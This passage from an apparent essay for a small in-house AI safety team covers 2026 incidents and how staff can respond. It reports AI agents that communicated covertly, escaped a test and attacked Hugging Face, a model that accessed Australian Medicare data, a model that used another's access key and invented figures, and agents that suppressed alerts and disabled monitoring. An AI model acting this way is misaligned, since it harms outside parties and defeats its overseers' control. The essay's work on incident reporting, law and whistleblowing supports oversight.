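The investigation had limits that matter to a small safety team. OpenAI limited it to 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May, and OpenAI's own response was also out of scope. The outside researchers therefore did not examine why the on-call staff had let the test continue. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version, although METR said the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and said those agents were often unreliable.

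METR estimated that it used about $400,000 worth of free OpenAI credits, about 1.5% of the $27 million compute budget considered earlier. The ten staff could therefore afford an investigation like this if the company gave them the records.

### The Medicare case

On 18 June, another unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, while searching for answers in a test. OpenAI learned of this in August, when the Hugging Face attack led it to review past training incidents. It did not notify the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

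This was 12 weeks after the access and 10 to 40 days after OpenAI found out. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public in late September. Emails and texts also showed delays on the government's side, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

OpenAI said the model had not accessed personal health records, and the company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that OpenAI had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information".

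Hugging Face had already announced a break-in and reported it to law enforcement, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet once it found the connection, but the Australian government had no reason to ask. An AI company's staff may be the only people who know about an incident like this, and the company can delay telling the victim for weeks without anyone outside noticing.

### OpenAI's reporting framework

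In September, after press reports of more agents misbehaving online, OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and six initial reports.

ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that any employee can flag a case under OpenAI's framework and ask the company to publish it. Senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether to investigate. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) describes a separate "Large Investigation" track for complex cases, particularly those involving outsiders, and reports that OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have belonged there. OpenAI intends to publish reports sooner, even before it has explained or fixed the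 behaviour. It admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

The table compares five incidents. The dates for the three smaller cases come from Mediafax, Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* and The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

| Incident | Happened | OpenAI found out | Outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|
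| Agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July |
| Model accesses Medicare statistics | 18 June 2026 | August | The government on 10 September, the public in late September |
| Model adds unrelated instructions to its own summaries | 18 July 2026 | 9 August | 16 September |
| Model uses someone else's access key, then invents the figures it was looking for | 15 May 2026 | 25 May | 16 September |
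| Model uploads a file so that it can cite it | October 2025 | 25 May 2026 | 16 September |

OpenAI found the misuse of the access key in ten days but took nearly four months to publish it. Better monitoring would not have shortened the delay in publishing. The framework might, but it is voluntary, and the people who decide what to publish work for the company whose models misbehaved. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators.

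### Where reports stall

The table shows a typical route for a report that keeps meeting resistance. The last column is a judgement, based partly on these incidents.

| Who receives the report | What they can do | Why it may stall |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Give staff time to investigate, or fix a test | Treats it as a fault in one test |
| Safety committee | Order an investigation, recommend a delay | Has not agreed what evidence is enough |
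| Board | Question the chief executive | Hears only what executives pass on |
| Outside investigator | Check the finding independently | Depends on the company for access |
| Regulator | Ask questions, and in some cases demand records | May lack legal powers or technical staff |

Legal protection for whistleblowers varies, so the last step is riskier for some employees than for others. Bringing in outsiders can also be risky. Two of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, one of them as METR's technical contact. They dispute the company's reasons, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Staff should get written permission for what they share before outsiders arrive.

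The Hugging Face warnings seem to have stalled near the bottom of this path. One team saw the message board in May, on-call staff saw it again in June, and in July responders treated the takeover as a security problem and fixed it. Nobody seems to have connected these observations and asked why the models kept doing this.

According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI later said that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting misalignment in training, including cases that don't resemble security incidents. The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst for their underlying motives, ideally with independent researchers. The ten could keep such a log themselves. Had one existed in May and June, anyone who connected the entries would have had a much stronger case than any one team had. They could also name a person to answer each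 report and set a deadline, so that a manager has to refuse in writing instead of letting it drop.

### Does evidence move leaders who aren't worried?

OpenAI changed little in May in response to evidence of strange behaviour in training. In July it repaired a service within days of evidence that it was broken, and it stopped training a whole family of models after evidence of harm to another company. Leaders acted most decisively when a problem had already harmed someone. David Robinson, who led OpenAI's safety transparency work until he resigned, called the company's approach reactive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. The essay *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* counts at least three failures in OpenAI's alignment training, beginning with the flattery episode of 2025, and argues that the company keeps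 making the same mistake.

Embarrassment can still lead to useful changes. After the incidents, OpenAI moved compute to safety and created the reporting framework. It also published initial guidelines on what a safety case for training should cover, including investigations of misalignment incidents, according to its research page. In September it wrote that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer", according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models*. Leaders willing to write that were already more worried than those in the scenario.

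A company with no reporting practice would probably have acted as OpenAI did up to 7 July, letting the test run, repairing the service and starting again. After finding the stolen credentials, it might have told Hugging Face as little as its lawyers allowed. It would have had no obvious reason to invite METR or search its old training records, so it might never have discovered the Medicare access. Its executives could then have truthfully said that they knew of no other incidents.

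At such a company, the ten would do better to report the finding as a security incident that exposes the company to legal claims, since someone there already handles such incidents and claims. They should first ask for something small, such as a monitor on the test servers or separate credentials for each agent. Before anything goes wrong, they could also propose a rule that if agents that should be isolated start communicating, the test stops until someone has read the transcripts. At OpenAI, that rule would have stopped ExploitGym on 27 June, two weeks before the attack.

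## Which laws and outside commitments can staff use as leverage?

An executive who turns down a request from the safety team usually faces no consequences. But if a law requires what the team asks for, refusing exposes the company to a lawsuit, and its lawyers have to take a position whether or not they believe AI scheming is a real risk.

Suppose the team wants a monitor on the company's internal agents and a manager says there is no time. The company has promised this monitoring in its published safety framework, which state law requires it to follow. The team can ask the general counsel how the company's next filing should describe the monitoring. She can get the monitor built, have the company publicly withdraw the promise, or tell the executives that they are about to break the law, all of which are harder than ignoring an email.

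### Three state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, enacted on 6 July 2026, is the first of the three to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard because developers run the same models in every state.

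SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The framework must cover ten topics, including the security of unreleased weights. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

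The company also may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A written warning therefore has some force, because an executive who has read that the monitoring doesn't work would probably struggle to claim good faith when he next describes it to the public.

The New York and Illinois laws share these thresholds and most of the wording. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the company to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic and to give the state three named contacts who can answer questions. It puts a new office in the Department of Financial Services in charge, which can consider further reporting requirements. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds the audit. The company must give the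 auditor access to unredacted documents, can't make payment depend on the result, and must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The auditor must also assess whether the company has named and empowered senior staff to carry out the framework.

A careless developer with revenue of $400 million would be exempt from much of this. Under SB 53 it would still have to publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents, but it would not face the law's fines, which apply only to large developers.

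### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its developer must test and secure the model, reduce its risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the EU requires disclosure directly to regulators, while California requires public disclosure.

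A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Staff at a company that has signed the code can use it much like a published framework. The larger difference from a framework is that the act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. As adopted, it let the European Commission start imposing these fines on these developers in August 2026. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million.

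| Law | In force | What staff can point to | Deadline for reporting an incident | Largest fine per violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Published framework, regular summaries on internal use, anonymous reporting channel | 15 days | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Detailed framework, regular summaries on internal use, named contacts | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
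| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with the framework and audits from 2028 | Independent audit, empowered senior staff, anonymous reporting channel | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | August 2025 | Risk assessments, the code of practice for companies that signed it | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |

### Do the laws reach models the company uses only itself?

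These laws partly cover models that a company uses only internally. Under SB 53, "deploying" a model means making it available to outsiders, so a company needs no public report for a model it keeps to itself. But its framework must cover the decision to use a model "extensively internally" and the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. New York and Illinois have the same rule, except that New York must agree to any other schedule. The EU act is less clear about internal use, because most of its duties begin when a developer puts a model on the European market.

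The summaries are confidential. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, lawmakers removed risk assessments of internal use from the public disclosures before passing it. The ten could still gain a lot by offering to write the summaries. Few people in the company will want the job, and whoever does it has a reason to ask every team how it uses the strongest models. Spending two weeks on each summary would take one person about 15% of a working year, which is worthwhile for access that a company might otherwise refuse.

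The deadlines for reporting incidents apply less often than they seem to. A "critical safety incident" is one of four things in all three state laws:

- theft of or tampering with weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

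Only the deception clause applies before anyone is hurt. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so under these definitions OpenAI would have had to report it only if lawyers judged that the agents' evasion met that clause. The incident in which a model read Australia's Medicare statistics probably wouldn't have met any of the definitions.

A short deadline could still have helped. If OpenAI had decided on 27 June, when its responders saw the agents' message board, that it had a reportable incident, a 72-hour rule would have required somebody to describe it in plain words by 30 June, a week before the tests resumed. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, when the agents were already attacking Hugging Face. The ten can ask the lawyers now which of last year's incidents would have qualified, so that nobody has to argue about definitions during the next one.

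### Who is protected when they report

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The ten would almost certainly qualify. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own manager or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's transparency rules.

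Showing that the company broke a rule is far easier than proving that a model may cause a catastrophe. Experts disagree about the risk of catastrophe, but anyone can check whether the company followed its own safety framework.

If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The court can award her legal fees and order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues.

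The law's protection has large gaps. It doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or outside researchers, so a safety researcher who passes a finding to METR without permission can't rely on it. Lawmakers also dropped contractors from the bill. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, found the law inadequate overall but credited it with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to post employees' rights. California employees the new law doesn't cover still have the state's general whistleblower law.

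Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must give the person who reports a monthly update, and share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The quarterly requirement may be the most useful part of the law for staff who have no line to the board. In a team of ten, though, colleagues could probably guess who wrote the report.

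Illinois copied the anonymous reporting channel and the rules on who can receive protected reports, and extended its general whistleblower law to cover good-faith reports of violations, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). New York's act has no whistleblower section. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive applies to breaches of the AI Act. It covers both employees and contractors and lets them go straight to the authorities, but it mainly helps people who work in Europe.

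### Pledges and promises to investors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reported that it covers internal controls and outside auditors but is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Forbes' *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (2026) reported that the accord also provides for a board committee. At a company that signed, the ten can ask who sits on that committee and offer to prepare its first briefing. Refusing would be awkward so soon after a public ceremony.

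Companies can also drop their promises. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it removed that pledge when it rewrote its safety framework, and it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). SB 53 was already in force but did not prevent this, because it lets a developer weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

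Statements to investors are harder to take back. A company that sells shares to the public in the United States has to disclose the main risks to its business, and shareholders can sue over material misstatements. Directors, and the executives who sign the offering document, can be personally liable. The ten are unlikely to write that document, but the company's lawyers have to check its claims. A company that tells investors it monitors its agents closely will want to know if 12 of its 30 agent systems have no monitor. Staff will have this opportunity only if the company goes public, and perhaps only once.

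### Assessors inside the company

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Anthropic's pledge to admit embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer with employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI signed its first agreements, with four organisations. The table draws on thezvi's account of the agreements.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limit |
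|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results on internal-only models |
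| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish information it learned only from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so.

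OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. As thezvi points out, the assessors get much less access than an employee has. They can't read Slack, OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety rules. The three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October think this structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants.

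A careless company would probably not invite any of these organisations, but its staff could ask the same questions. Apollo plans to test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. The ten could list the company's current evidence for each claim on one page, where a claim with no evidence would be hard to overlook, and take it to the lawyer who drafts the internal-use summaries.

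### Has anyone enforced any of this?

There seems to be no public case of a state fining a developer under these laws, and two of them haven't taken effect. The main test so far is a lawsuit under older law. On 16 November, the day OpenAI announced its assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. He called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth and speed ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

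The suit makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first alleges, among other things, that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it trained and tested its models, in violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second alleges that unsafe testing was a public nuisance, a harm to the community at large. Neither claim depends on SB 53's definition of an incident, and no court has ruled on either.

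OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major developer has found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company cited its technical reports, stronger safeguards and misalignment framework as evidence of good faith.

Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted one violation for each of the 80 incidents he mentions, the two named companies would together owe $400,000. SB 53's largest fine for one violation would cover only half an hour of Anthropic's computing bill, which came to about $2 million an hour in the first half of 2026. An executive could sensibly ignore fines this small, but Bonta also wants the judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up profits from the practices he objects to, either of which would cost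 far more.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping before the Hugging Face attack, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. An unanswered warning can therefore become evidence in a lawsuit, so a company lawyer who knows about the case has a reason to make sure someone answers the ten's warnings. The suit also treats OpenAI's public assurances about safety as potentially deceptive, which gives even a voluntary pledge some legal weight.

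Lawyers could also draw a worse lesson from the same facts, that it is safer to investigate less. The figure of 80 incidents came from OpenAI's own reports to the attorney general, and the complaint cites the company's October disclosure that its internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A company that looked less carefully would have had less to hand over. SB 53 similarly requires a developer to summarise any assessment of internal risk it makes, so a developer that makes fewer has less to report. If the general counsel begins asking staff to put less in writing, the ten can answer that an incident would look worse in court if nobody had investigated it and a victim then discovered it.

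### Could Congress cancel the state laws?

The Trump administration has tried for a year to override state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to challenge them in court. It also cut some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House urged Congress to act and argued that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute, so the state laws stand for now.

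The leading bills in Congress would replace state duties with federal ones. A draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. But it would have required an audit every six months and protected whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). At that rate, a violation lasting six months could bring a fine of about $180 million, compared with $1 million in California. Their later FRONTIER Act would bar states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Laws that apply to every business, such as the one Bonta is using, would still apply.

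Even a developer that takes misalignment seriously may lobby against rules its own staff could use. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would have barred states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports, according to Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Under the draft, the federal government could halt a training run only if the commerce secretary persuaded a single court in Washington that the danger was imminent, and the order would expire after 45 days. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better and blamed poor communication. Anthropic said it would rewrite the section on state law.

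*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Trahan now wants a federal minimum that leaves stricter state laws in place. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the technology industry still wants one national standard, while Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI". President Trump could veto whatever Congress passes, so the state laws will probably last through 2027, though that is a guess. A small team can prepare for losing these laws by getting useful practices written into company policy while the law still requires them, since a company is unlikely to rush to drop a process it already runs.

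### Safety or paperwork?

All of these state laws could produce little more than paperwork. Auditors in Illinois check a company against its own standards, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains, so a company with vague standards will pass easily. Lawmakers also removed the strongest provisions before the bills became final. California cut its largest fine from $10 million to $1 million. New York's act originally allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. It would also have banned the release of a model that its developer judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes. Lawmakers dropped that ban, and none of the three laws prohibits a company from releasing a dangerous model.

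The value of these documents depends on who writes them. "A person reviews every high-severity alert within five working days" is a promise that an employee can check and an attorney general can enforce, while "We monitor internal use of our models" commits the company to almost nothing. The ten should try to get two or three sentences of the first kind into the framework, describing things the company already does, because the lawyers will strike out anything it might fail to do. After that, a manager who wants to stop reviewing the alerts needs the company to publish a weaker framework and explain why.

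Lawyers and compliance staff will push for vague promises, which are safer for them. The team's best chance to get specific ones is probably while someone is drafting the framework, or at the yearly review that California's SB 53 requires. Developers in Illinois have to publish their frameworks from January 2028. A team that expects dangerous models within months can't wait for the first Illinois audit, but it can use California's law now.

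## Is it better to stay quiet, object openly or leave?

Staff who can't get a useful promise into the safety framework, or an answer to a warning, will sooner or later wonder whether to stay. In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organisation *exit* and trying to change it by complaining *voice*. *Loyalty* is the attachment that makes people put off leaving and complain first. A complaint counts for more if the person making it could easily leave. But the people who care most about a problem are often the first to go, and the organisation then gets fewer complaints.

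Leaving usually solves the leaver's own problem, as when a passenger tired of late trains switches to the bus. But a researcher who resigns because she fears her company's next model will still be exposed to its risks. Leaving makes sense for her only if she can reduce the risk more from outside, or if her presence was making it worse.

### The case for staying

Shlegeris has talked to many people who left leading AI companies because they thought their employer wasn't cautious enough. Most had found the work very unpleasant and thought their research would go better elsewhere, he wrote in a reply to a reader of *Ten people on the inside*. Most had not directly criticised the company afterwards. He usually advises such people to stay if the company has very few safety staff, though it depends on their skills. He does not give this advice about Anthropic, where many others would try to install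 reasonable safeguards anyway.

If one of the ten leaves, the company loses a tenth of its safety staff and perhaps the only person who knows how the monitor works, while losing one of the 119 people Glass.ai counted at Anthropic is a loss of under 1%.

Other readers disagreed about why people had left. One thought that only one or two safety staff had quit a leading company in protest at its policies, and that none had thought staying was workable. Another counted about six who had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. A former OpenAI employee wrote that distrust of the leadership was a significant reason for leaving and that bad safety policies were not. Someone who expects leaders to break their promises has little reason to bargain for new ones, so better policies would not have kept this person.

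A harder objection is that the people who left knew better than any outsider whether they could achieve anything, and they decided they couldn't. That is real evidence against staying, but it comes mostly from researchers who wanted to do good research. Shlegeris needs people who will put up with an unpleasant workplace to install and maintain safeguards, and another reader doubted that staying had been impossible for anyone willing to do that.

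Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for an international treaty to pause development of the most advanced AI. She thinks safety-minded people should not work at these companies at all. "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic," she told Liron Shapira in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. Her view has some merit at a company that talks about AI risk but does little about it, since its executives can mention the ten whenever critics complain. But without the ten, the company would very probably build the same models and would not have the monitor.

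### Contracts that kept leavers quiet

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement that would have permanently limited what he could say about the company. He apparently gave up a sizeable stake in it, according to News Anyway's *Meet the AI Whistleblowers Risking Everything to Expose Big Tech’s Blind Spots* (2026). That May, Vox reported that departing employees who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. Within about a week, OpenAI promised not to take anyone's vested equity and released most former employees from the terms. The cause is unusually easy to trace because OpenAI gave way on the clause that the press had just described. The "Right to Warn" letter, in which current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked companies to let them speak openly about risks, came out in June, after that change.

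A similar dispute broke out at Google DeepMind in Britain in 2026, over a contract clause that banned staff from criticising Google for life. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, says he raised the clause in a formal disclosure in September and nothing changed, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. He then resigned over Google's military work and posted the clause online on 21 October. The same day Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had left for similar reasons, told the BBC about the clause. Dozens of current staff joined the complaint on an internal messaging platform. On 30 October a Google executive told them the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave.

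Kirsch's complaint inside the company had failed, but nine days of publicity won a concession. Google gave up little, because British law already voids any contract term that stops a worker from making a protected disclosure, and existing contracts stayed unchanged. Google also said it had "recently" removed the lifetime ban for new hires, so that change may have come before the protest.

Kirsch and Liguori both left over military contracts, so the clause was a side issue for them, and the military work continued.

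### Open letters

In 2018 Google withdrew from a Pentagon project after its employees petitioned against it. It later lifted its restrictions on military AI, according to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*. In March 2026 nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A month later Google announced a classified AI deal with the Pentagon. These events are good evidence that collective protest can stop a project, but also that the company can take up similar work later.

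The letter closest to the ten's concerns is "Pacing the Frontier", from July 2026, in which more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic asked for a collective slowdown in AI development so that safety research could keep up. After OpenAI fired them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 of the signatories were from OpenAI. That is nearly 9% of its staff, if it still had about 4,500 employees.

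There is little sign that the letter itself changed any company's plans. Amodei and Altman endorsed pacing only in September, after METR's report on the Hugging Face attack and a widely read resignation. But the letter did supply the word "pacing", which the three researchers say Jasmine Wang coined, and when executives suddenly needed a position, hundreds of their own staff had already signed one they could adopt.

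### Four resignations in 2026

The table gives the main reason each person stated. The sources are Scripps News for the first two people, Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* for the third and The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* for the last.

| Who left | Job | When | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mrinank Sharma | Head of safeguards research, Anthropic | February | It was hard to make sure that the company's values really guided its actions |
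| Zoë Hitzig | Researcher, OpenAI | February | Advertising in ChatGPT could lead the company to influence users in ways nobody can prevent |
| Jacob Coxon | Pre-training researcher, Anthropic, earlier OpenAI | September | Both companies were racing towards AI that improves itself |
| David Robinson | Led safety transparency, OpenAI | October | A culture of launching first and fixing problems later |

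Hitzig's reason for leaving was unrelated to misalignment. Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI and other threats, but his resignation had no visible effect on Anthropic, which that same month dropped its pledge to pause development. Nobody can say what Anthropic would have done if he had stayed.

Coxon's resignation had by far the largest audience. His announcement drew over 170 million views in about a week, and lawmakers and celebrities referred to it, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. Yet other people had said much the same, including William Saunders, who told a US Senate committee in 2024 that he had resigned from OpenAI because he had "lost faith" that it would make responsible decisions.

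Timing probably explains much of the difference. By September 2026 the public had heard about months of AI agents escaping their developers' control. Coxon said METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had shocked him, and he resigned days after reading it. Part of the attention his resignation received was therefore due to the investigators' work.

The political results were modest compared with the size of the audience. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by thezvi, quotes figures from the pollster David Shor showing that voters' concern about AI rose as much in one week as in the whole previous year. AI still ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues, and Understanding AI expected no new federal law before 2027. On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Altman promised to admit embedded assessors, matching a commitment from Anthropic. Two rival companies are unlikely to have devised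 such a policy within four days, so the resignation may have affected the timing of the announcement more than its content.

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but that he worried about what would happen as the pressure grew. He had worked there for only four months and left before any of his shares vested, so he had no financial interest in praising the company.

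Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Hubinger could say this without resigning, but an employee of the company in Shlegeris's scenario might be fired for saying it.

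Coxon worked on pre-training, which makes models more capable, so his departure didn't remove any safeguards. The same is true of Robert O'Callahan, who resigned from Google soon afterwards because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper. If one of the ten safety staff resigns, however, the company loses safety work while its capability research continues in full.

Robinson left a safety job after three and a half years at OpenAI, where he had helped draft the company's safety framework and overseen the safety reports on 12 launches. His essay in The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, asked AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields. It also asked them to develop the science to make sure that models behave well when nobody is watching before building much more capable ones. According to thezvi, who quotes the essay, as far as Robinson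 knew he had never had a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe.

Joshua Achiam, who is still at OpenAI, called the core of this criticism substantial and correct. The company said it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring during training, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. Before Robinson left, OpenAI had already promised to admit outside assessors, so there is no good reason to credit him with that. His successor will write the next safety report and may be less willing to include awkward results.

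### The three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had all worked to keep models' written reasoning readable. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of how the dismissals came about.

In the summer, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, proposed that companies should avoid designs that let models reason for longer without writing down the steps. Balesni sent a link to the proposal to an OpenAI Slack channel that included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and colleagues had drafted a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI also authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he then showed Greenblatt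 a version without company secrets.

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, so Korbak's job involved talking to him. They talked on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, a private messaging app.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made the model more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report confused. OpenAI opened a leak investigation within weeks. Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the chats with Greenblatt used disappearing messages. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings at two o'clock and fired them.

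OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced by Financial Express, its research leaders said the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the researchers' letter, and that OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports the company's claim that it had found a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI has not said publicly what the breach was. A spokeswoman said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the firings.

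The researchers say they never received a written explanation. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email, which the company had given her for recruiting. She had asked IT to remove the access, and when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes. All three researchers and Greenblatt deny leaking anything to The Information.

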